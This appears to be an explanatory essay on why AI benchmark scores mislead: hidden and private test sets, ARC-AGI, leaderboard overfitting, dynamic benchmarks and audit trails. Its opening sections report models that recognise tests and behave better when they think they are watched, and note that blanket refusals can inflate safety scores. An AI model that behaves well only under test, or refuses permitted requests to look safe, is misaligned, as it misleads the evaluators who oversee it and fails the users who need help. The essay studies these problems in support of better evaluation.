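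In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models recognise tests by asking them whether conversations came from tests or real use. Given one conversation of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour, so experiments that change only its belief about being tested give stronger evidence that recognition affects behaviour. When Anthropic suppressed internal signals linked to recognising tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved more in some tests.

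The test by peralice described earlier did something similar by mentioning a benchmark in the instructions, which made Claude Fable 5.2 cheat much less but hardly affected Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1 with or without the mention, but recognition of the benchmark exaggerated its lead, roughly doubling it.

It could reverse one if models differ enough. If a model recognises a share q of tests, its measured failure rate is

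q × f₁ + (1 − q) × f₂,

where f₁ is its failure rate when it recognises a test and f₂ its rate when it doesn't. Suppose model A fails 10% of the time in either case. Model B fails 2% of the time when it recognises a test and 20% otherwise, and it recognises 80% of tests. B's measured failure rate is 5.6%, so it ranks above A. If B never mistakes real work for a test, it fails 20% of the time in actual use.

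A developer could end up with model B unintentionally. Training on artificial scenarios rewards good behaviour in them, so a model may learn to behave well only when a situation looks artificial. If the developer then tests several versions and keeps the one with the fewest failures, it may choose the version that is best at recognising tests. New scenarios written in the same style would not reveal the problem, because they would contain the same signs of being a test.

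Recognising a test can also make a model look less safe. A model that thinks a scenario is fictional may do something it would refuse to do in real life, because it sees no real harm in it. If a model behaves equally well everywhere, recognising tests doesn't change its score. A high recognition rate alone is therefore weak evidence of whether a safety ranking is right.

### A simulated market for AI models

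*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated the AI market, since nobody can rerun the real one with different tests. Six developers divided their budgets among research, safety and product work over 40 monthly rounds, and 51 groups of customers chose among them using published scores and their own experience. Each model had six abilities, including safety, and the benchmarks rewarded a different mix of abilities from the one customers needed.

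The researchers compared public benchmarks with private ones. When language models played the developers, making all the benchmarks private brought scores closer to customer satisfaction on 10 of 13 benchmarks but moved them further apart on the other three. This happened because they had assumed that private tests would weight abilities slightly differently. The change in a score was

c · (w_private − w_public),

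where c lists a model's abilities and the two w's are the weights each version of the test gives them. A private medical test, for example, gave more weight to reasoning, in which the simulated models were strong, and less to knowledge. Scores rose although the models had not become more useful to medical customers.

These results depend on weights and customer needs that the researchers chose. Counting only the customers who care most about safety would reverse the result for four of the 13 benchmarks, from moving closer to moving further apart or the other way round. The simulation also leaves out developers' internal release tests, and Dave and colleagues say it does not predict any real market.

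### Where the parallel with ability tests breaks down

Reward models resemble the entries on an ability leaderboard in that many developers pursued the same public score with similar methods, and their later gains often failed to carry over to other tests. For finished models, there is no well-documented case of a developer entering a special version in a safety ranking, the way Meta entered a special version of Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena.

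A model that refuses every doubtful request may do well on a test of harmful requests, but customers who need help will notice and may switch to a competitor. This may discourage developers from using excessive refusals to raise safety scores, even though it is one of the easiest ways to do so. Customers are much less likely to notice a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test, so the market may do little to discourage that.

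It is unclear whether pressure to pass safety tests has favoured models that exploit shortcuts. Developers rarely publish how many versions they tested before a release, what they changed after a failure, or how the rejected versions behaved in situations that did not look like tests. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that safety results can stop a release, but it doesn't show whether the work that follows a failed test makes the next model safer or only better at passing.

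## Held-out tests, equal preparation and changing tests

Test makers have tried to keep shortcuts from raising scores by hiding the test items, limiting what developers learn from each result, training every model equally before the test, or continually replacing the items. Each method stops only some shortcuts. For example, hiding the items keeps the answers out of training data, but a cue that appears throughout the test helps a model just as much on hidden items.

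### Public, semi-private and private items

ARC-AGI, which the researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, shows how this hiding works. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle follows a different rule, so memorising one answer shouldn't help with the next.

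The first version had 1,000 puzzles, 800 of them public, according to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024). Another 100 are semi-private. The organisers don't publish these, but they send them to commercial models over the internet, so a model's developer could in principle keep them. The organisers use the last 100, which are private, to test programs that run without commercial models.

ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the tests, requires developers to agree not to retain the semi-private puzzles. It also watches the gap between public and semi-private scores for signs of overfitting. *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*, published by ARC Prize, includes an early comparison of these scores.

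| System | Public puzzles (%) | Semi-private puzzles (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ryan Greenblatt's system | 42 | 43 |
| icecuber, a 2020 contest winner | 39 | 17 |
| Claude 3.5 | 21 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 5 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 8 | 4.5 |

The old contest winner lost more than half its score on the hidden puzzles, partly because the public puzzles in this version are easier. Here, the hidden set corrected the scores without changing the ranking of the five systems.

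Small gaps between public and semi-private scores are hard to interpret. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, describes a system that scored 76.1% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and 72.9% on the semi-private ones, the highest verified score at the time. ARC Prize now accepts a gap of up to 3 points for outside entries on ARC-AGI-2. But with only 120 semi-private puzzles, a score near 73% has a standard error of about 4 points, so chance alone could produce a larger gap than the rule allows, unless the organisers matched the two sets very closely. Land also points out that the official run had no access to tools and took place partly during a period of failures in OpenAI's service.

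A gap between public and hidden scores also doesn't mean much unless evaluators know which set is harder. The third version of ARC-AGI, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions: 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 private. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced it, describes the public games as materially easier than the hidden ones, but ARC Prize's current policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones. Equal scores on the public and semi-private sets would be reassuring if the public games are easier, but if they are harder, equal scores could mean that the model was tuned to them.

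### Models trained on the test

Public test items are most dangerous when a developer trains on them directly. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* tried this with six small models of at most 250 million parameters. The benchmark was again HELM Lite, which has ten tests. In one experiment, the researchers trained each model on the items from nine tests and kept the tenth unseen.

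One version of BART, an old and very small language model, then beat the best score on HELM's leaderboard on all nine tests. It scored 88.5% on MMLU, against the leader's 80.9%, and 99.5% on a set of legal questions, against the leader's 75.7%. It scored zero on the unseen test, a set of elementary science questions on which the leader scored 97.2%.

A single hidden test would expose this model if its score were reported separately, but not if it were averaged with the others. The model averages 83.7 over all ten tests, including the zero, while a hypothetical model that matched the leaderboard's best score on every test would average 76.7. A leaderboard that combines hidden and public items into one score can therefore still rank a cheating model first, so it should report the hidden score separately.

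The experiment is a worst case, and its authors call such training unlikely in normal practice.

### What hiding leaves in place

A program that replays recorded human moves scores 100% on the public games of ARC-AGI-3. The leading models scored at most 0.5% on the semi-private games when the test came out. *ARC-AGI-3* calls tuning to known games "task-specific overfitting", which hidden games prevent. The paper also describes "domain-specific overfitting", in which a developer trains a model on thousands of artificial games of the same kind, or builds good strategies for such games into the software around the model. This raises the score on hidden games too, without making the model better at anything else.

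The organisers tested the second possibility by hiring researchers to build such software with access to only three of the public games. On a variant of one other game, the software raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1%, but on another the score stayed at 0%. The official leaderboard therefore excludes software built for the test, but it can't exclude training done inside a company.

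There are signs that this has happened with the older puzzles. The puzzles reach a model as grids of numbers, and *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly translated the numbers into ARC's colours in its reasoning, although its instructions mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model most likely learned the colour code from public ARC material in its training data. Chollet and colleagues argue that a capable model can overfit a private set without seeing it if the public and private puzzles are similar enough, so this doesn't mean that any hidden puzzle leaked. They can't say how much overfitting helped or whether any developer intended it.

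The third version was meant to be harder to prepare for. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra six months after that version came out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best semi-private score of 62.7% when the model could carry forward only its own written notes, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own system for preserving earlier reasoning. With that system, the model needed fewer moves than the median successful human on 96% of levels. It also wrote down the rules of each game in a compact notation as it worked them out.

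That looks like real skill at this kind of game, but a hidden set of the same kind of game can't show whether the skill extends further. The two scores also show that the surrounding software can matter as much as the model. A rival tested only with its own notes could trail by 37 points for that reason alone.

Safety tests have the same limitation. AILuminate's hidden prompts stop a developer from training on the exact requests, but a model that refuses whenever it sees an alarming word will do just as well on prompts it has never seen. Secrecy can also make some faults in a test harder to find. People found many of the grading flaws in SWE-bench Pro by reading its public tasks, which outsiders can't do with a hidden test.

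### Contest rules as a pattern

A hidden test that many developers take one after another becomes less secret each time. In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) propose treating a test as leaked once anyone shares it online or sends it to a model over a network. By that standard, every semi-private test has leaked. They instead recommend contests in which all entrants face new items at the same time.

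Some contests score entries against answers that don't yet exist at the deadline, so memorising answers or submitting repeatedly can't help. In CAFA 5, 1,625 teams predicted what certain proteins do. The organisers scored the predictions months later, after laboratories had published new findings about those proteins. The Konwinski Prize froze its entries for three months, then tested them on software issues that developers had reported in the meantime.

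During its 2025 contest, ARC Prize showed scores on a semi-private set of puzzles but chose the winners by their scores on a private set. A contestant who had fitted the semi-private puzzles by trial and error would have lost that advantage when the winners were chosen. As a further safeguard, contestants had to share their solutions before seeing the final result.

Contests don't remove artefacts, though, and Sculley and colleagues themselves give an example. In a contest on detecting signals from extraterrestrials, the organisers added artificial signals to real telescope recordings. They matched the averages carefully, but their software stored the artificial signals with less numerical precision, which left tiny differences that were enough to tell the two kinds of recording apart. A hidden test set made with the same software would have contained the same differences.

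Contests may also leave out the models people most want to compare, because a secure contest runs entries offline and so excludes commercial models that exist only on their owners' servers. The winner of the 2025 ARC contest scored 24% on the private puzzles. Around the same time, Chollet and colleagues verified that a system built on Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% on the same version of the test, at about 150 times the cost per puzzle. Sculley and colleagues also have an interest in the matter, since nearly all of them work for Kaggle. The winners of Kaggle's pet adoption contest had obtained the private answers.

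### How much a hidden test can reveal

Even a test that never leaks becomes less reliable with repeated use, because developers learn from the scores. The Ladder, a leaderboard method, slows this by announcing a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that this protection weakens when a leaderboard reports scores for several abilities and lets users weight them as they like.

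But many more models then count as record holders. Suppose three models arrive in turn. The first has an error rate of 10% in mathematics and 90% in coding, the second has 40% in both, and the third has 90% in mathematics and 10% in coding. With equal weights, the second model sets a record because its average error is 40%, compared with 50% for the first. The third averages 50% and sets no overall record, but it is the best model for someone who needs only coding. A leaderboard that serves both kinds of user has to announce all three results, and each announcement reveals a little about the hidden items.

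Allouah and Duchi work out how many test items n a leaderboard needs to keep its best scores accurate over k submissions, at a fixed level of accuracy. In the worst case,

n grows like log k for a fixed number of criteria,

n grows like √k once the number of criteria reaches a multiple of log k.

Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions (k) doubles log k but multiplies √k by ten. Because log k grows slowly, a fairly small number of criteria is enough to lose most of the Ladder's advantage. Naming only the best model for each weighting, without scores, doesn't avoid the problem. Allowing comparisons on only one criterion at a time helps, because the number of criteria would then have to grow in line with k to cause the same loss.

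They then attacked saved results from four real benchmarks. The attack takes two existing models with different strengths and creates thousands of random rules for choosing which model answers each question. It submits all the rules, keeps those that receive favourable feedback, and combines them by majority vote. The result is a false winner if it ranks first on the reused items but not on items held back from the attack. The table gives the share of 250 trials that produced a false winner.

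| Benchmark | Submissions | Only overall records announced (%) | Results by task announced (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HELM Capabilities | 32,768 | 56.0 | 93.2 |
| LiveBench, October 2024 | 2,048 | 76.0 | 88.4 |
| HELM Lite | 32,768 | 0.8 | 99.2 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, first version | 32,768 | 61.2 | 100 |

In the last column, the leaderboard still withheld any entry that an earlier entry matched or beat on every task. No attacking system ranked first on the held-out items, so all of the attacking systems' apparent wins were false.

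This is strong evidence that detailed feedback can put the wrong model first, but much weaker evidence that it has, because no ordinary developer submits 32,768 random combinations of two models. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in normal development. They found that ignoring improvements of half a point or less on the HELM Capabilities leaderboard partly fixed it, reducing the rate of false winners to 8.4% with overall records and 66.8% with results by task. A higher threshold would lower these rates further but hide more real progress.

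Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* describes a stricter practice. ARC Prize publishes game-by-game results only for the 25 public games and gives a single total for each hidden set. It also tells developers not to expect repeated testing while they improve a model. The drawback is that users can't see which hidden games a model failed or whether it would suit their own work.

### Giving every model the same preparation

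Another approach is to allow developers to prepare models for tests but try to make the preparation equal. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) fine-tuned every model on a benchmark's training examples before scoring it on the test items. They did this for 61 open models on each of 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models.

They measured how well two benchmarks agree about the order of the models with Kendall's τ. If P is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order, then, ignoring ties,

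τ = 2P − 1.

The average τ between two benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means the share of model pairs they ranked in opposite orders fell from 24% to 12%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The two mathematics benchmarks had agreed no more closely than unrelated tests, with a τ of 0.55, but their τ rose to 0.84.

In the opening worked example, training both models on the same examples would teach the more skilled model A the cue that only B had learned, and A would move ahead. Equal training also reduces the gain from last-minute tuning, as Chen and colleagues found with Winogrande.

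However, this works only if all the models pick up the cue equally well. The training examples contain the same artefacts as the test, and MultiNLI, whose cues are well known, is one of the 24 benchmarks. Rankings might agree more after training partly because some models are better at learning any regularity, useful or not. Zhang and colleagues have some evidence that fine-tuning didn't create the agreement. Before any fine-tuning, they ranked the models by how well each predicted text from 2025, which none could have seen in training. For models without instruction training, this ranking had a τ of 0.78 with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning. The agreed order therefore reflects something general about the models, though that could include a general ability to find cues.

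Equal preparation doesn't erase memorised test answers either, so a model that has already memorised them keeps its advantage after every model has trained on the practice examples.

The models also ranged in size from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. After equal training, a single factor explained 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70% before, and models trained with more computing scored higher on it. Much of the added agreement between rankings may therefore reflect differences in model size, and rankings of similarly sized models could agree less.

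The method is hardest to apply where competition is strongest, because some companies don't easily allow outsiders to fine-tune their models and many newer benchmarks have no training examples. Zhang and colleagues blame the companies for the first problem and ask benchmark makers to supply the missing examples. Even with full access, the method would measure what a model could do after further training, which matters to someone who plans to adapt it, but a customer who uses the model as sold needs the ordinary score. On a safety test, the extra training would change the behaviour that the test is supposed to measure.

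ARC Prize instead tries to compare models that have had no special preparation. Both approaches aim at fairness, but an evaluator can train models equally, whereas no outsider can check that a closed model wasn't specially prepared.

### Items written to fool current models

Dynamic benchmarks replace their items over time. For some, people write new items that current models get wrong, as Yixin Nie and colleagues had them do for Adversarial NLI in 2020. A writer saw a short text and tried to write a sentence whose relation to the text a model would misjudge. If the model failed and other people confirmed the writer's answer, the item could enter the test. The researchers then trained a stronger model on the new data and repeated the process, for a total of three rounds. Dynabench, a website that Douwe Kiela and colleagues described in 2021, extended the idea to other tasks.

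Asking writers to find sentences that mislead the current model addresses artefacts more directly than hiding test items does. If the model relies on the word "not", the writers will soon discover sentences where "not" misleads it. However, they find only the cues that the current model uses, and they may introduce new ones.

In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) asked whether such rounds keep producing better models. In their basic setting, developers can always find a model with an error rate of at most ε on the current data. Writers then find all the model's mistakes, and the organisers mix these into the data for the next round. If ε is zero, each new model avoids every earlier model's mistakes. No two models then share a mistake, so a majority vote of any three models is always right.

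With small errors allowed, the vote is nearly as good. It fails only where at least two of the three models fail, and each later model has trained on the earlier ones' mistakes. If the organisers mix the data equally and start from the right source, the vote's error is at most

6ε²,

or 0.06% when ε is 1%. That is a large improvement on a single model. But beyond three rounds, Shirali and colleagues prove that there is no guarantee of getting below the order of ε², however many rounds follow.

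The reason is that each old batch becomes a smaller part of the data. After t rounds, the data consist of t + 1 equal parts. A model allowed to get 5% of the whole wrong could make all its errors in one part, and so fail 20% of that part after three rounds and all of it after 19. The model can stay within the benchmark's error limit while losing what earlier models had learned. A more elaborate design, which runs several sequences of rounds and combines the results, reduces the error to the order of ε³ but would be much harder to organise.

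Wrong labels make matters worse, because they account for a larger share of a model's apparent failures as the model improves. Suppose 2% of possible items have the wrong label, and a model gives the right answer to all of them. Test writers who collect the model's apparent failures will include these items. If the model really fails on 8% of items, a fifth of the collection is mislabelled. When real failures fall to 0.5%, the mislabelled share rises to four fifths. Having other people check each item reduces the number of wrong labels, but it can't settle cases where reasonable people disagree.

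The theory describes the worst case for the quality of the models that a benchmark helps produce. It has little bearing on whether the benchmark ranks those models correctly, which is the subject of an older objection. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue that a test made of one model's failures rewards other models for differing from it, whether or not they are better.

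| Model | Score on all items (%) | Score on items the reference model fails (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reference model | 80 | 0 |
| Equally good model with unrelated errors | 80 | 80 |
| Better model that still fails half of those items and no others | 90 | 50 |

The best model comes second on the filtered test. A developer who noticed this could move up the leaderboard by avoiding the reference model's training data, so that the two models made different mistakes. Bowman and Dahl add that such a test leaves out skills the reference model already has, so nobody would notice if a new model lacked them.

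Later experiments support part of this objection. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) filtered existing tests with many reference models. The filtered tests were harder, but they contained more items on which people disagreed, and the ranking depended on which reference model was used. These findings come from automatic filtering, so they may not apply fully to items that people write from scratch.

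Experiments on training data gave mixed results. In 2021 Divyansh Kaushik and colleagues had people write questions either freely or to fool a model. Models trained on the questions meant to fool a model usually did better on other tests of that kind, but worse on a varied set of tests from other sources. In 2022 Eric Wallace and colleagues had people write items to fool successive models over 20 rounds, using a small set of texts. These items contained fewer artefacts than ordinary ones, and models trained on them made 26% fewer errors on a test written by experts than models trained on ordinary items. Real rounds can therefore remain useful well beyond the third, at least on a narrow subject. Neither study shows that such items rank competing models fairly.

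Bowman and Dahl propose keeping an ordinary test for regular use and holding occasional contests in which people try to fool every system. The contests would compare systems by how hard they are to fool, so no single model would serve as the reference. They also recommend larger ordinary tests, because the differences between models shrink as models improve. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 98% to 98.1% takes about 100 times as many test items as detecting one from 80% to 81%.

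### Items renewed by date

The other kind of dynamic benchmark uses recent material, whether or not models find it difficult. LiveBench takes questions from sources such as new research papers and news articles, and keeps its latest questions private for a time. LiveCodeBench collects programming problems with their publication dates, so an evaluator can limit a model's test to problems published after its training ended.

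Bowman and Dahl's objection doesn't apply here, since no model chooses the questions. Replacing the questions regularly also limits adaptive overfitting. But the attack on LiveBench needed only 2,048 submissions to produce false winners in most trials, so the questions would have to change before developers had submitted that often. The new questions, like any fresh test set, would still contain the artefacts of their source, and the grader would still have the same flaws.

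The best evidence for this approach is that dates can reveal contamination. When Naman Jain and colleagues introduced LiveCodeBench in 2024, they found that some DeepSeek models did much worse on problems from one website that had appeared after the models' training. Other models didn't show the same drop, which suggests that the newer problems weren't simply harder. There is similar evidence from older static tests. A 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, cited in Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026), compared coding problems that closely resembled a model's training data with those that resembled it least. Performance differed by 32% to 62.5%. Familiar problems may also be easier, so memorisation may not explain the whole difference.

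Good evidence from the last two years is harder to find. In the first round of the Konwinski Prize, whose result came out in July 2025, the winner solved 7.5% of the new issues, while the best systems at the time were solving about three quarters of SWE-bench Verified. The gap is a poor measure of contamination because the contest ran open models on limited hardware, and its issues had not gone through the same selection as SWE-bench Verified's.

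Each new version of ARC-AGI is a different and harder test. The first version appeared in 2019, and *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on that version's semi-private set in late 2024, or 88% with far more computing power. The second appeared in early 2025, and Land's system reached 73% within a year. The third lasted about six months before GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score. ARC Prize plans a new version roughly every year, which may no longer be often enough.

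Replacing the questions also means that new scores can't be compared directly with old ones. A model that scores 70% on this month's questions may be better or worse than one that scored 75% on last month's, depending on how hard each set was. To compare them, the organisers have to retest all the models or keep some old questions in the new test, and those old questions can leak.

### An audit trail for every score

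None of these remedies shows how many of a test's items are faulty. Ganhotra proposes that every published leaderboard have an audit trail. For a coding benchmark, the audit trail would cover how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests impose, what the organisers did about leaks, and how uncertain the scores are. It would also include a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

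This would have helped with SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI didn't publish its verdict on each task it had checked, so outsiders couldn't recalculate the ranking without the faulty ones. Ganhotra also points out that developers already know about some of the problems. OpenAI still reported its SWE-bench Pro score for GPT-5.5, with a note about evidence of memorisation, and Anthropic still reported its score for Claude Opus 4.7, with a similar footnote.

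The proposal also covers companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on one called Expert-SWE, compared with 68.5% for its predecessor. It did not describe the tasks or how anyone had checked them. Such a test is well protected from leaks to rivals, but outsiders can't tell whether its grader works or whether the company tuned the model to it.

A detailed enough audit trail lets other people estimate how much to correct a score. If it also included the number of versions a developer tried in private, they could use Yang and Chen's method to check whether a lead was too large to be luck.

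Full disclosure conflicts with secrecy, however. Publishing a verdict on each hidden task may reveal what the task is, and publishing each model's result on it gives developers detailed feedback that makes the test less reliable over time. One compromise is to publish everything about retired items and let an independent auditor examine those still in use. ARC Prize's outside academic panel reviews the general method but doesn't check individual results.

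Test organisers could combine several of these remedies by using recent items, keeping them hidden, announcing few details and publishing a full audit once the items are retired. That would deal with most leaks and much of the luck. They would still need cue-free versions to deal with artefacts, which none of the remedies below reliably removes.

| Remedy | Flaw addressed | Flaw left | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
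| Held-out items | Leaked answers | Artefacts; grading flaws; adaptive overfitting through repeated scores | Outsiders can't inspect the items |
| Limited feedback | Adaptive overfitting | Artefacts; grading flaws; leaked answers | Users learn less about each ability, and small gains stay hidden |
| Contests with new items after the deadline | Leaked answers; adaptive overfitting | Artefacts in the new items; grading flaws | New items for every contest; many closed models can't enter |
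| Equal preparation | Unequal familiarity with the test and its cues | Inflated scores; memorised test answers | Training every model; needs practice data and access to the model |
| Items written to fool current models | Cues that those models rely on | New cues; disputed labels; a bias against models similar to the reference model | Paying writers and checkers for every round |
| Items renewed by date | Leaked answers; adaptive overfitting to old items | Artefacts of the source; grading flaws | Regular retesting; scores from different dates aren't comparable |
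| Audit trail | Undisclosed grading flaws and leaks | Faults that the audit misses; the published score itself | Expert time; may expose hidden items |
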